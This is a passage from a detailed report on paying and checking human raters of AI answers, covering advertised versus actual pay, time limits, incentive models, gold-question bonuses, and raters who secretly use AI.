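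| Access to future work | Looking good on the firm's metrics | She picks the answer she expects other raters to pick |

*Incentive Structures*, a guide for AI developers by the recruiting firm Mercor, recommends hourly pay, at least at the start of a project. Mercor argues that pay per task encourages shortcuts and leads raters to avoid difficult work. In the team's batch, raters paid this way would take the resignation letters and leave the questions about resigning. Instructions also tend to change within a month, and each change alters how long a task takes, so the customer has to renegotiate the price.

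Mercor has a financial interest in higher pay for raters because it takes a fixed percentage of what they earn. But it admits that hourly pay gives raters no reason to be efficient, and it suggests watching for people who are unusually slow. It also describes mixed schemes, such as hourly pay with a bonus for volume, and warns that the bonus can encourage rushing unless the firm also sets a quality requirement.

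A time cap can undo the benefit of hourly pay, because a rater whose task runs past the cap is effectively paid per task. Suppose the team pays 45 dollars an hour but for no more than 5 minutes per comparison. A rater then earns at most 3.75 dollars per comparison, so someone who spends 12 minutes on each makes 18.75 dollars an hour.

Access to future work can influence a rater more than any bonus, because without it she loses all her income from rating. If the data firm keeps the raters who agree most with the others, a rater who notices the missing insurance warning risks losing that work by choosing B.

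### Advertised rates and actual earnings

Recruiters advertise high rates for some professionals. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes offers to civil rights attorneys. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* gives Mercor's own figures for its listings. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) summarises an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada, who compared advertised rates across countries on Scale AI's platform Outlier.

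Workers themselves report lower figures. Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates Google's AI products, for a September 2025 Guardian article, which Casilli (2025) reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*.

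| Work | Dollars an hour | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorneys | 400 | Recruiters' advertisements, in PYMNTS |
| Psychiatry experts | Up to 350 | A Mercor listing, in CBS News |
| Doctors in the United States | Up to 180 | Outlier's advertisements, in Infobae |
| Average across Mercor's AI training jobs | 105 | Mercor, in CBS News |
| Generalists | 50 | A Mercor listing, in CBS News |
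| Specialist "super raters" at GlobalLogic | From 21 | Workers, in the article Casilli reposted |
| Generalist raters at GlobalLogic | From 16 | The same |
| US data workers of many kinds | 15 (median) | Survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Swahili-language work in Tanzania | Up to 12.50 | Outlier's advertisements, in Infobae |
| Tagalog-language work in the Philippines | Up to 7.50 | The same |

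Credentials, country and employer all differ between these rows, so the table doesn't show how much any one of them matters. Platform seems to matter a good deal. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's own count of advertised rates in the four weeks to 4 December 2026, gives a median of 180 dollars for medical and nursing roles at one platform and 37 dollars at another. For law, the medians run from 20 to 141 dollars. The team should ask its data firm what raters receive, because it can't work that out from the price it pays the firm.

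Actual earnings are often lower than the advertised rate. In circe's essay *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, a friend of the writer took a job writing mathematics problems for Outlier after two hours of unpaid onboarding. The advertised rate was 50 dollars an hour, but half his tasks were reviewing other people's problems, which paid 25. If both kinds of task took equally long, he averaged 37.50 an hour before counting the problems that earned him nothing because the model solved them too quickly. This is a second-hand account of one worker.

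Waiting for tasks has the same effect on a larger scale. Two-thirds of the workers in the union survey spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. Someone with the survey's median of 29 paid hours at 15 dollars an hour who also waits eight hours unpaid earns 11.76 dollars an hour overall.

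Rates can also fall during a contract. In November 2025, Mercor ended Musen, a project for Meta that had employed about 5,000 people at its peak, and offered contractors a similar one called Nova. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that the new rate was 16 dollars an hour instead of 21. A contractor would have to work 31% more hours to earn the same. Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that Mercor's email cited "project scope changes" as the reason for ending Musen. Futurism's *Short Changed* adds that Mercor justified Nova's lower rate in its offer by promising steadier work and higher limits on weekly hours. All three accounts draw on Business Insider's reporting.

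### Time limits, withheld pay and unclear standards

One GlobalLogic rater told the Guardian that her time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words each, sometimes more. Reading two such answers once takes about 4 minutes at an ordinary pace, so the 4-minute skim in the example leaves no time to check anything. Another rater said her managers first told her to put quality before quantity, but two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

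Google replied that its suppliers employ the raters. It said the ratings are one of many data points it uses to measure its systems and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, hurried ratings would distort Google's measurements of its products more than they would affect training. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

Other workers describe losing pay when they exceed the time limit. A rater at the data firm Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that if he spent ten minutes on a video with a five-minute allowance, he got paid for five. A former Outlier worker said some tasks expired at the limit and then paid nothing. In 2026, the Turkish news site Bianet interviewed a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time per task and withheld pay for overruns, while the number of people on the project tripled. She went from billing twenty hours a week to three hours in total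 over her last two weeks.

A time limit that cancels all pay for a task is worse for the ratings than one that only stops further pay from accruing. A rater with one minute left and a statistic still to check will probably submit whichever answer she currently favours, since checking could cost her everything she has earned on the task.

In the union survey, 69% of respondents had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of them said it was often too short for accurate work. Every week, a third of respondents frequently skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason, which suggests that the hardest requests go to the raters least worried about time. Some raters aren't allowed to skip tasks that they lack the expertise to judge. The Guardian, citing TechCrunch, reported that in December 2024 Google told contractors working on its Gemini models to stop skipping such tasks and instead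 rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest.

Preparation is often unpaid too. About a quarter of respondents got no pay for training, and 53% got none for the tests that qualified them for work. Raters who lose money by studying the instructions will tend to study them less, so even a well-written rubric would have less effect.

Only 14% of respondents found it completely clear how they had to perform to stay in good standing. Nearly a third had been suspended, usually without pay. One GlobalLogic worker told the Guardian that when two raters disagreed, they held a meeting to reach consensus, where "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". A data firm could report excellent agreement after such meetings, and the team could not tell that one rater had given up a correct objection.

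Platforms also reserve wide powers over pay. Cook's *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour* cites terms that let Outlier hold payments while it investigates a task, withhold "some or all amounts accrued" after a violation, and close accounts without notice. Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses in California, according to Infobae. The defendants deny breaking the law and say the workers were independent contractors. A judge had provisionally approved the settlement but had not issued a final ruling by 17 November 2026. A Texas lawsuit alleges that Mercor misclassified professionals as contractors while setting their rates, controlling their hours and monitoring their screens, and that it deducted hours before paying them.

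The union survey probably overstates how common these problems are. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, which tends to attract people with complaints, and the respondents included content moderators and search raters as well as people who judge AI answers. Many respondents valued working from home at hours they chose, and wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 platform workers, and according to Infobae, nearly all of them also described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay. The survey and interviews are reasonable evidence that the practices exist at several firms, but they don't measure how many wrong ratings the practices cause.

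### When only part of the job is measurable

A bonus meant to get careful work without tripling the price can backfire. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). When a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, paying for the measured parts draws effort away from the others. For example, teachers who earn more when test scores rise may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

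A rater's work has the same structure. A data firm can see whether she fills in every field, writes a tidy justification and keeps to the format. It can't easily see whether she looked for facts that both answers leave out. Let $v$ be her effort on this visible quality and $h$ her effort on hidden quality, and suppose that the work costs her

$$\text{cost} = \tfrac{1}{2}(v+h-4)^2$$

The rater is most comfortable when her total effort is 4. She would rather do a decent job than sit idle, but effort above 4 becomes increasingly tiring. With flat pay, she chooses a total of 4 and doesn't mind how she divides it, so she is willing to spend 2 on each if the team asks.

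Now the team adds a bonus of 1 for each unit of $v$. She raises her total effort to 5, where the burden of one more unit equals the bonus it earns. Effort on $h$ earns her nothing, so she puts all of it into $v$, choosing $v=5$ and $h=0$. She is working harder than before, and every measure the firm can see has improved.

Suppose the user's benefit is $v+3h$, because an overlooked insurance warning matters more to him than a tidy justification. Under flat pay, the benefit was 2 + 6, or 8, and the bonus reduces it to 5. With a smaller bonus of 0.1 per unit, she chooses $v=4.1$ and $h=0$, so the benefit falls to 4.1. A bonus of 4 per unit would bring the benefit back to 8, but the team would pay 32 in bonuses for the same benefit the user got under flat pay.

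The result depends heavily on the assumption that the two kinds of effort are interchangeable, so that only their total tires her. A more general version is

$$\text{cost} = \tfrac{1}{2}(v-2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(h-2)^2 + c\,(v-2)(h-2)$$

where $c$ describes how much extra work on one part makes the other more tiring. Setting $c=1$ gives the original formula, and $c=0$ makes the two parts independent. The table shows what the same bonus of 1 does in each case.

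| $c$ | Visible effort $v$ | Hidden effort $h$ | User's benefit (8 without a bonus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 1/3 | 3.13 | 1.63 | 8 |
| 1/2 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 7.33 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In this version, the bonus helps the user if $c$ is below one third and harms him if it is above. Time limits probably raise $c$, because a rater with five minutes has to give up searching for omissions in order to polish her justification. A bonus for visible quality is therefore riskiest when the time limit is tight.

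The bonus also harms the user only if hidden quality matters enough. In the original example, a unit of $h$ must be worth more than 1.5 times a unit of $v$. That is plausible for a question about quitting a job, but not for the tone of a resignation letter, where a reviewer can see nearly everything that matters.

The strongest reason to doubt the case for flat pay is that it assumes raters work willingly without a bonus. If all effort were unpleasant, with disutility $\tfrac{1}{2}(v+h)^2$, a rater on flat pay would do nothing. The user's benefit would be 0 without the bonus and 1 with it. This may describe an anonymous worker who guesses her way through a batch, for whom a strong incentive is better than none.

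Holmström and Milgrom also considered dividing work between people, so that one job has the easily measured tasks and strong incentives, and another has the hard-to-measure tasks and weak incentives. The advice team could offer a bonus to the raters who judge wording and pay a flat hourly rate to those who look for omissions. Tasks with known answers can measure some of the quality that is otherwise hard to see, but a bonus based on them rewards raters only for finding the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to plant.

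### Experiments on pay, quality and reliance on AI

Paying more for each task doesn't necessarily get better work. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk sort traffic-camera images by time. People who earned more per task completed more tasks but weren't more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, which may explain why higher pay didn't motivate them to be more careful.

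The form of pay did matter in a second experiment, which used word puzzles. Mason and Watts got better work for less money when they paid for each completed puzzle rather than for each word found. This supports paying raters for each finished judgement rather than for each comment or flagged error, though finding words is very different from judging advice.

Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues later tested performance-based pay in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015). According to the summary by Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2026), such pay improved quality only on tasks where extra effort improves the result. Looking up A's statistic is such a task, because a rater who tries harder is more likely to discover that the source doesn't exist. Trying harder won't help her predict whether this user's business will survive, because she can't find out how much he has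 saved.

AI assistance gives raters another way to save effort. Holstein and colleagues describe someone who can accept the AI's answer for free or work out her own at an effort cost of $\lambda$. If the difference in payoff between being right and wrong is $S$, she accepts the AI's answer whenever

$$P_{AI} \geq P_H - \frac{\lambda}{S}$$

where $P_{AI}$ and $P_H$ are the chances that the AI and she are right. Suppose 3 dollars depend on a correct judgement, and thinking it through costs her the equivalent of 60 cents. She then has reason to accept an AI that is right 65% of the time even though she would be right 80% of the time, because 0.8 − 0.6/3 is 0.6. An extra 75 cents for each correct answer she works out herself would remove this temptation. So the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues observed among raters need not come from misplaced trust, and warning people that the AI can be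 wrong won't make their own effort any cheaper.

To test such bonuses, Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify up to 30 distorted images in five minutes. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had classified the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had classified the image themselves when the AI had low confidence. Everyone could earn at most 1.80 pounds from these payments.

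| Result | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but the bonus on every image also slightly reduced accuracy. Some participants said that when they already agreed with the AI, they chose to solve the image only to collect the money. The last row overstates this kind of gaming, because someone who honestly works out the right answer also matches the AI whenever it is right.

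The targeted bonus raised accuracy by about seven percentage points on the images where human judgement was most valuable, but by only one point overall. It also increased mental strain and slowed people down. Multiplying the averages suggests that people offered the bonus each gave roughly 15 correct answers in five minutes, compared with 16 for those without it. The bonus would suit a team that needs a few hard judgements to be right, but might not suit one that needs many answers.

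The design would be hard to copy for personal advice because it requires a correct answer to pay for and a reliable measure of the AI's confidence. Holstein and colleagues expect more difficulty where quality is subjective or the outcome appears only after a long delay. Classifying a blurred image for a few pence is also very different from judging whether someone should resign.

Little other research helps fill the gap. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with AI. Most of the researchers set pay by rule of thumb, and only 12 of the papers discussed how incentives might have affected the results. Among the few studies that deliberately varied pay, one found that rewards affected over-reliance and another found that higher stakes had no effect on trust in the model. The tasks differed too much for these results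 to contradict each other.

### Pay and time for the 10,000 comparisons

Higher pay per task mostly makes raters work faster, so the team should pay by the hour, without a cap that cancels earnings. It then doesn't have to match the 45 dollars an hour that a rater could make by skimming at 3 dollars a comparison. It can pay contractors 30 dollars an hour, towards the upper end of what the journalists in Nieman Lab's report earned, and experts 105 dollars an hour, which is Mercor's average. The minutes below are assumptions that the team should replace with times from its pilot.

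| Requests | Judgements | Minutes each | Hours | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, tone and short summaries | 5,500 | 5 | 458 | 13,750 |
| Advice that depends on checkable facts | 2,500 | 12 | 500 | 15,000 |
| Advice with costly omissions or hidden errors | 1,000 | 30 | 500 | 52,500 |
| Quarrels, risky plans and reassurance | 1,000 | 12 | 200 | 6,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 1,658 | 87,250 |

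The total includes 500 hours of expert work and is slightly less than the 90,000 dollars it would cost to spend 12 careful minutes on every comparison at 45 dollars an hour. The data firm's fee and paid time for reading revised instructions are extra. The reading time would cost 3,000 dollars if 50 contractors each spent 20 minutes a week on it for six weeks.

The contract with the data firm should state the rate raters receive, require pay for training and waiting, and give raters an appeal before any suspension. If a rater regularly takes far longer than others on similar requests, a supervisor can look at how she spends the time, since she may be padding her hours or may be the only one opening the sources.

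The team can test the arrangement before committing to it by randomly assigning half of its pilot raters to $3 per comparison and half to uncapped hourly pay. Both groups judge the 40 pairs with hidden errors and the 40 with omitted bad news. If the hourly group takes longer and finds more of the faults, the extra pay is improving accuracy. If it takes longer but finds no more, the raters probably lack knowledge rather than time, and the team should spend less on contractors' hours and more on experts or better search tools.

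## Checking the work and tying bonuses to it

Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but a rater who earns 30 dollars an hour can still spend the hour clicking at random. The team has to check some of the work to find out who is careful, and may want to pay a bonus to the raters who pass. How well either step works depends on how much the team can learn about a rater from a single check.

### Four kinds of check

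In an expert review, someone who knows the subject rejudges a sample of the rater's comparisons, ideally before seeing her choices, and the team counts how often the two agree. A gold question is a comparison with a known correct choice, mixed in with the ordinary ones. To test a rater's consistency, the software shows her a pair she judged some days earlier, with the order of the two answers swapped. It can also record how long she spends on each comparison.

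Developers often combine these checks. *Play Favorites* (2025), which measures how far AI judges favour their own answers, needed reliable human scores for comparison. The study mixed in answers altered to deserve low scores on a particular quality, and had a more expert team separately label 210 randomly chosen items. It removed any rater who repeatedly failed the altered items and had other raters redo that person's work. This last step is easy to forget, but removing a careless rater doesn't correct the labels they have already supplied.

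Timing is the easiest check to run, but also the easiest to misread. The crowd workers in *HREF* took about 180 seconds per comparison on average, with a standard deviation of 79, so even ordinary work varies a lot. If a rater judges two long answers in 40 seconds, she hasn't looked up answer A's statistic. If she takes twelve minutes, she may have looked it up or taken a break. The team should compare her times with other raters' times on the same pairs, since short answers take less time to read.

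| What the rater does | Gold questions with obvious answers | Repeated pairs in swapped order | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | Fails | Fails | Fails if she is quick |
| Always clicks the left-hand answer | Fails | Fails | Fails if she is quick |
| Skims and picks the warmer answer | Usually passes | Passes | Fails if she is quick |
| Reads closely but misses omissions | Passes | Passes | Passes |
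| Copies an AI's choice | Usually passes | Usually passes | Fails if she is quick |
| Picks the worse answer on purpose | Fails | Passes | Passes if she is patient |

An expert who doesn't share the rater's blind spots could in principle catch all of these, but would have to review a large number of comparisons to do so.

### How many checks it takes to judge a rater

In the model that Liu, Wang and colleagues use, a rater attends to a share $\eta$ of her items and flips a coin on the rest. Her chance of passing any one check is

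$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}$$

where $c$ describes how informative the check is. If $c$ is 0, an attentive rater passes no more often than a guesser. If $c$ is 1, a fully attentive rater always passes.

For expert review, $c$ is the average of $4(p - \tfrac{1}{2})(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2})$, where $p$ is the chance that an attentive rater picks B and $p_e$ is the chance that the expert does. If both are 80%, $c$ is 0.36, and an attentive rater agrees with the expert only 68% of the time. For repeated pairs, $c$ is $1 - \delta$, where $\delta/2$ is the chance that an attentive rater changes her choice the second time. This check compares her choices only with each other, so it doesn't depend on whether other people share her preferences.

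The table shows the formula's results for two raters, one who attends to every item and one who attends to 60% of her items. The last column gives the estimated number of checks the team needs to reduce its chance of misjudging either rater to about 5%.

| Check | $c$ | Pass rate with full attention | Pass rate with 60% attention | Checks needed per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review of close calls (80% pick B) | 0.36 | 68.0% | 60.8% | 480 |
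| Expert review of clear cases (95% pick B) | 0.81 | 90.5% | 74.3% | 55 |
| Repeated pairs, if attentive raters change 5% of choices | 0.90 | 95.0% | 77.0% | 35 |
| Repeated pairs, if attentive raters change 32% of choices | 0.36 | 68.0% | 60.8% | 480 |
| Gold questions that attentive raters never miss | 1.00 | 100% | 80.0% | 14 |

Liu, Wang and colleagues made a similar calculation for four preference datasets. On three of them, an expert would have to inspect between 100 and 500 items per rater before errors became reasonably rare, even if the expert knew exactly how people's preferences divided on every pair. The fourth needed far fewer because it contained mostly clear cases. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that a company with the budget for so much inspection could hire the experts to do the rating. The advice team can't inspect that many items per rater, because if 50 contractors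 share the 8,000 comparisons that don't need experts or a varied group, each makes only 160.

The paper therefore recommends repeated pairs, which beat expert review whenever $1 - \delta$ exceeds the expert's $c$. In simulations, repeats did better over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on the dataset with the most close calls. But no raters took part in the comparison. Liu, Wang and colleagues took people's preferences from reward models and existing scores, and assumed $\delta$ is small. Their main bonus calculations set $\delta$ at 0.02, which means an attentive rater changes only one choice in a hundred.

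A later study suggests that people's judgments can be much less stable than that. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair used remembered facts about them. Ten people judged 75 of the pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68%). The figure was 74% when they had originally called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better."

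If those ten people were fully attentive, $\delta$ is 0.64 and repeats are no more informative than expert review of close calls. If they were perfectly stable whenever they paid attention, they attended to only 36% of the pairs. It's impossible to tell from the 68% alone which explanation is right. The sample is also small, and participants could call a pair a tie. This apparently counted as a change, so they would look less stable than if they had been forced to choose.

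Repeating pairs is a better check on raters when the question has a firmer answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a substantial delay and in reversed order, every new score was within one point of the old one. Scoring within one point is a looser standard than making the same choice twice, but similarity is also easier to judge consistently than preference. The team should therefore repeat pairs that differ in something a rater can find in the text, such as the insurance warning, rather than pairs where the choice depends on taste.

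Even then, a high score only shows that a rater is consistent. A rater who overrates answer A for its warmth the first time will probably do so again.

### A bonus for getting 16 of 20 right

Gold questions need the fewest checks, so they are the natural basis for a bonus. Suppose the team mixes 20 of them into each contractor's work and pays a bonus to anyone who gets at least 16 right. If a rater gets each question right with probability $a$, independently of the others, she passes with probability

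$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=16}^{20} \binom{20}{k} a^k (1-a)^{20-k}$$

A rater with 90% accuracy passes 95.7% of the time, one with 70% accuracy passes 23.8% of the time, and a guesser passes 0.6% of the time. Suppose careful work costs the rater 10 dollars more than guessing, with her effort counted in money. A bonus of $W$ dollars makes care worthwhile if

$$(0.957 - 0.006)\,W > 10$$

so the bonus must exceed about 10.50 dollars.

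The pass mark has to be low enough that careful contractors rarely miss the bonus through bad luck. If all 50 contractors were 90% accurate, about two of them would still miss it. With a pass mark of 18, a third would miss it, and the bonus would have to rise to nearly 15 dollars to make careful work worthwhile, because careful work would earn the bonus less often.

### Why raters ease off towards the pass mark

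The calculation above gives the rater only two options, but she can also be fairly careful. Suppose she gets a gold question right whenever she attends to it and guesses otherwise. If she attends to a share $\eta$ of her work, her accuracy is then $(1+\eta)/2$. Suppose also that attention gets harder to sustain as she gives more of it, and costs her $15.6\,\eta^2$ dollars. An accuracy of 90% then requires $\eta = 0.8$ and still costs her 10 dollars.

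With the 10.50-dollar bonus, she would no longer aim for 90% accuracy. After subtracting the cost of her effort, she would gain only a few cents on average at 90% but about a dollar at 85%, so the team has to pay more. The table shows what a 20-dollar bonus is worth to her, after the cost of effort, on tests of 20 and 100 gold questions, both with a pass mark of 80% correct.

| Accuracy | Cost of effort | Chance of passing, 20 questions | Average gain, 20 questions | Chance of passing, 100 questions | Average gain, 100 questions |
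|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $2.50 | 23.8% | $2.25 | 1.6% | −$2.17 |
| 80% | $5.63 | 63.0% | $6.97 | 55.9% | $5.56 |
| 85% | $7.66 | 83.0% | $8.94 | 93.4% | $11.02 |
| 90% | $10.00 | 95.7% | $9.14 | 99.9% | $9.98 |
| 95% | $12.66 | 99.7% | $7.29 | 100.0% | $7.34 |

Of these levels, the rater does best to aim for 90% with 20 gold questions and 85% with 100. The longer test measures her more precisely, so she needs a smaller margin above the pass mark. With a very long test, she would aim only slightly above 80%. By going from 20 questions to 100, the team would pay for five times as many checks and get less careful work, unless it also raised the pass mark.

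Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, show that this happens under fairly general conditions. When a company checks $n$ items, a rater who responds to the bonus settles above the pass mark by a margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n / n}$. If a careful rater's effort stayed the same, her risk of failing would fall exponentially as the test got longer, but the bonus gives her a reason to reduce her effort until some risk remains.

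### Threshold bonuses and proportional bonuses

The team could instead pay for every correct answer, for example 2.50 dollars for each gold question a rater gets right beyond the ten she would expect from guessing. A guesser earns nothing on average, and a rater with 90% accuracy earns 20 dollars, about the same as under the threshold. Each extra percentage point of accuracy is worth 50 cents to her, wherever she starts. With the effort costs above, she does best at exactly 90% accuracy, and that doesn't change if the team uses 100 questions and pays 50 cents for each correct answer beyond 50.

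Proportional pay also avoids a threshold where getting 15 answers right instead of 16 costs the rater 20 dollars. But a rater with fewer than ten right would owe money. If the team sets the minimum at zero, a guesser earns about 2.20 dollars on average, because she is paid when she happens to score above ten and owes nothing when she scores below it.

Both papers compare the bonuses by asking how much worse off the company is than it would be if it could observe the rater's effort directly and pay for that. Call the difference the shortfall. For large $n$, it behaves as follows:

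$$\text{threshold: } \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n \log n}}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{proportional: } \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{I\,n}\right)$$

$\Theta$ means the shortfall is proportional to the expression in brackets, apart from factors that don't depend on $n$. $I$ is the information that one check gives about effort, which in the first paper's model is $c^2/(1 - c^2\eta^2)$, with $\eta$ at the level of effort the company would ideally choose. If the team goes from 20 checks to 100, these rates imply the shortfall shrinks to about a fifth of its size with a proportional bonus and to a little over a third with a threshold. Liu, Wang and colleagues also prove that no other form of bonus can improve on the proportional rate, although another might have a smaller constant factor.

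Better checks also reduce the shortfall. If the ideal $\eta$ is 0.8, one gold question that attentive raters never miss gives as much information as about 20 expert reviews of close calls. A bonus for agreeing with an expert about matters of taste would depend mostly on luck.

These results rest on several assumptions:

- The rater dislikes risk, so an uncertain bonus is worth less to her than its average. For a rater who doesn't mind risk, a suitable proportional bonus would have no shortfall even with a single check.
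- She can choose any level of effort, and each increase is at least as costly as the one before. If she could choose only from a few fixed levels, the shortfall from a threshold bonus would shrink exponentially with the number of checks, and no other form of bonus would do better.
- More careful ratings bring the company smaller and smaller additional benefits, and payments stay within fixed limits.
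- The company knows enough about the rater's costs and tastes to work out how she will respond.
- She brings the same care to checked and unchecked items, which rules out the shift of effort towards measured work that Holmström and Milgrom described.

The company rarely knows how hard each rater finds the work, which is a good reason to consider a threshold after all. Liu, Cai and colleagues note that a threshold gives the company clearer control because it keeps effort close to a level the company has chosen. A proportional bonus could produce 90% accuracy from one rater and 75% from another who finds the work more tiring. The team could combine the two by paying in proportion to the score and moving anyone who scores below 14 to paid retraining.

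Giving 50 contractors 20 gold questions each would add 1,000 judgements, which would take about 120 hours at the team's planned pace and cost about 3,600 dollars. Bonuses averaging 20 dollars per contractor would add another 1,000 dollars, bringing the total to about 5% of the planned budget. The cost of checking rises with the number of raters rather than the number of comparisons, so a few people who each do a lot of work are cheaper to monitor than many who each do a little. With fewer raters, however, each person's quirks would affect the results more.

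### An experiment with gold questions

A good gold question has a clearly correct answer and looks like the ordinary questions. If the answer is debatable, a thoughtful rater can fail the question. Once raters can recognise the gold questions, the score measures only how carefully they answer those.

Liu, Cai and colleagues propose finding such questions automatically by selecting the pairs of answers for which a reward model predicts people's preference with the most confidence. In the tenth of pairs with the most confident predictions, more than 90% of the predictions matched the recorded preferences on most of the six datasets they examined. They suggest using several dozen to a hundred gold questions and having experts check the model's selection.

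They tested the method with 90 people on the research platform Prolific. Each person saw nine pairs of answers from a safety dataset and picked the safer answer in each. Two of the nine were gold questions, for which a reward model put more than 99.99% probability on one answer. Half the participants saw these two unchanged, and the other half saw them with an added sentence identifying the question as an attention check and giving the answer to select. In both groups, people who got both gold questions right received a bonus worth half their base payment. The researchers then compared accuracy on the remaining seven pairs.

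| Type of gold question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pair with an instruction to select an answer | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful participants from careless ones somewhat better. But the two gaps differ by only four points, less than a third of one question out of seven. The instructions may also have confused people. One told participants to select an answer that explained how to use social media to hurt an ex-partner, although their task was to pick the safer answer. Someone who judged the answers carefully but overlooked that added instruction would have failed.

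The seven other pairs were also easy, because the researchers had kept only pairs for which another reward model gave the recorded preference a probability above 90%. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether gold questions identify people who judge close calls well or notice what an answer leaves out. Since everyone could earn a bonus, the experiment also can't show that the bonus made anyone more careful.

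### Raters who use AI

A rater can pass gold questions without reading them by asking an AI assistant to choose. If the assistant gets 95% of them right, she passes the 16-of-20 test 99.7% of the time. A bonus for correct answers makes this more tempting.

*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 404 Media, September 2026) reports that firms supplying OpenAI's contractors had dismissed several people for using AI in their work. Cox spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents, one of which indicates that some projects involve more than 10,000 people. One contractor said colleagues used AI "all the time" and that nothing else got people removed so quickly. Another admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, said its contracts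 forbid the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

The documents also tell contractors who review others' work not to use AI detectors, because they "are not reliable". Reviewers look for repeated words, typical AI punctuation and very fast work, and they should judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They aren't allowed to tell a rater why they suspect her, since she could then hide her AI use better. That makes sense for catching cheats, but it leaves a wrongly accused rater unable to answer the charge. The advice team should have someone outside the project examine the evidence before a dismissal, even if the rater can't see all of it.

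Measured rates of AI use vary widely with the platform and with what researchers count. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded their keystrokes, pasting and tab switching. They suspected fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific of writing at least one answer with AI, compared with more than 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, but had no independent proof of who had used it. They also cite a 2023 estimate that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI to summarise texts. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions to some of one laboratory's studies.

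Studies that look for AI systems completing whole surveys on their own report much lower figures. *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026) summarises a preprint by Prolific's researchers, who attributed fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses on 12 platforms to chatbots. Mechanical Turk was the exception at about 16%. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, describes a similar comparison in an open letter, with rates at or below 1% everywhere except Mechanical Turk. Prolific has an interest in reassuring its customers, but its figures don't contradict Xu and Malkin's, because a person who pastes in one AI-written paragraph isn't an automated respondent.

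None of these studies measured paid raters who compare AI answers. Clicking on one of two answers takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so raters may be more tempted to use AI for their written reasons than for their choices. It is also unclear how much a bonus adds to the temptation. A registered trial, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, is designed to vary pay and performance bonuses and measure how many people use AI. The registry lists it as in development, with an end date in December 2026.

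Simple deterrents to AI use have mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign that any of them did. In an earlier experiment on a different task, up to 24% of crowd workers ignored such a request. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but also lowered the quality of the data. Because AI can pass ordinary attention checks, Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and adding open-ended questions that people and AI tend to answer differently. When the researchers tested software agents that operate a web browser, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people.

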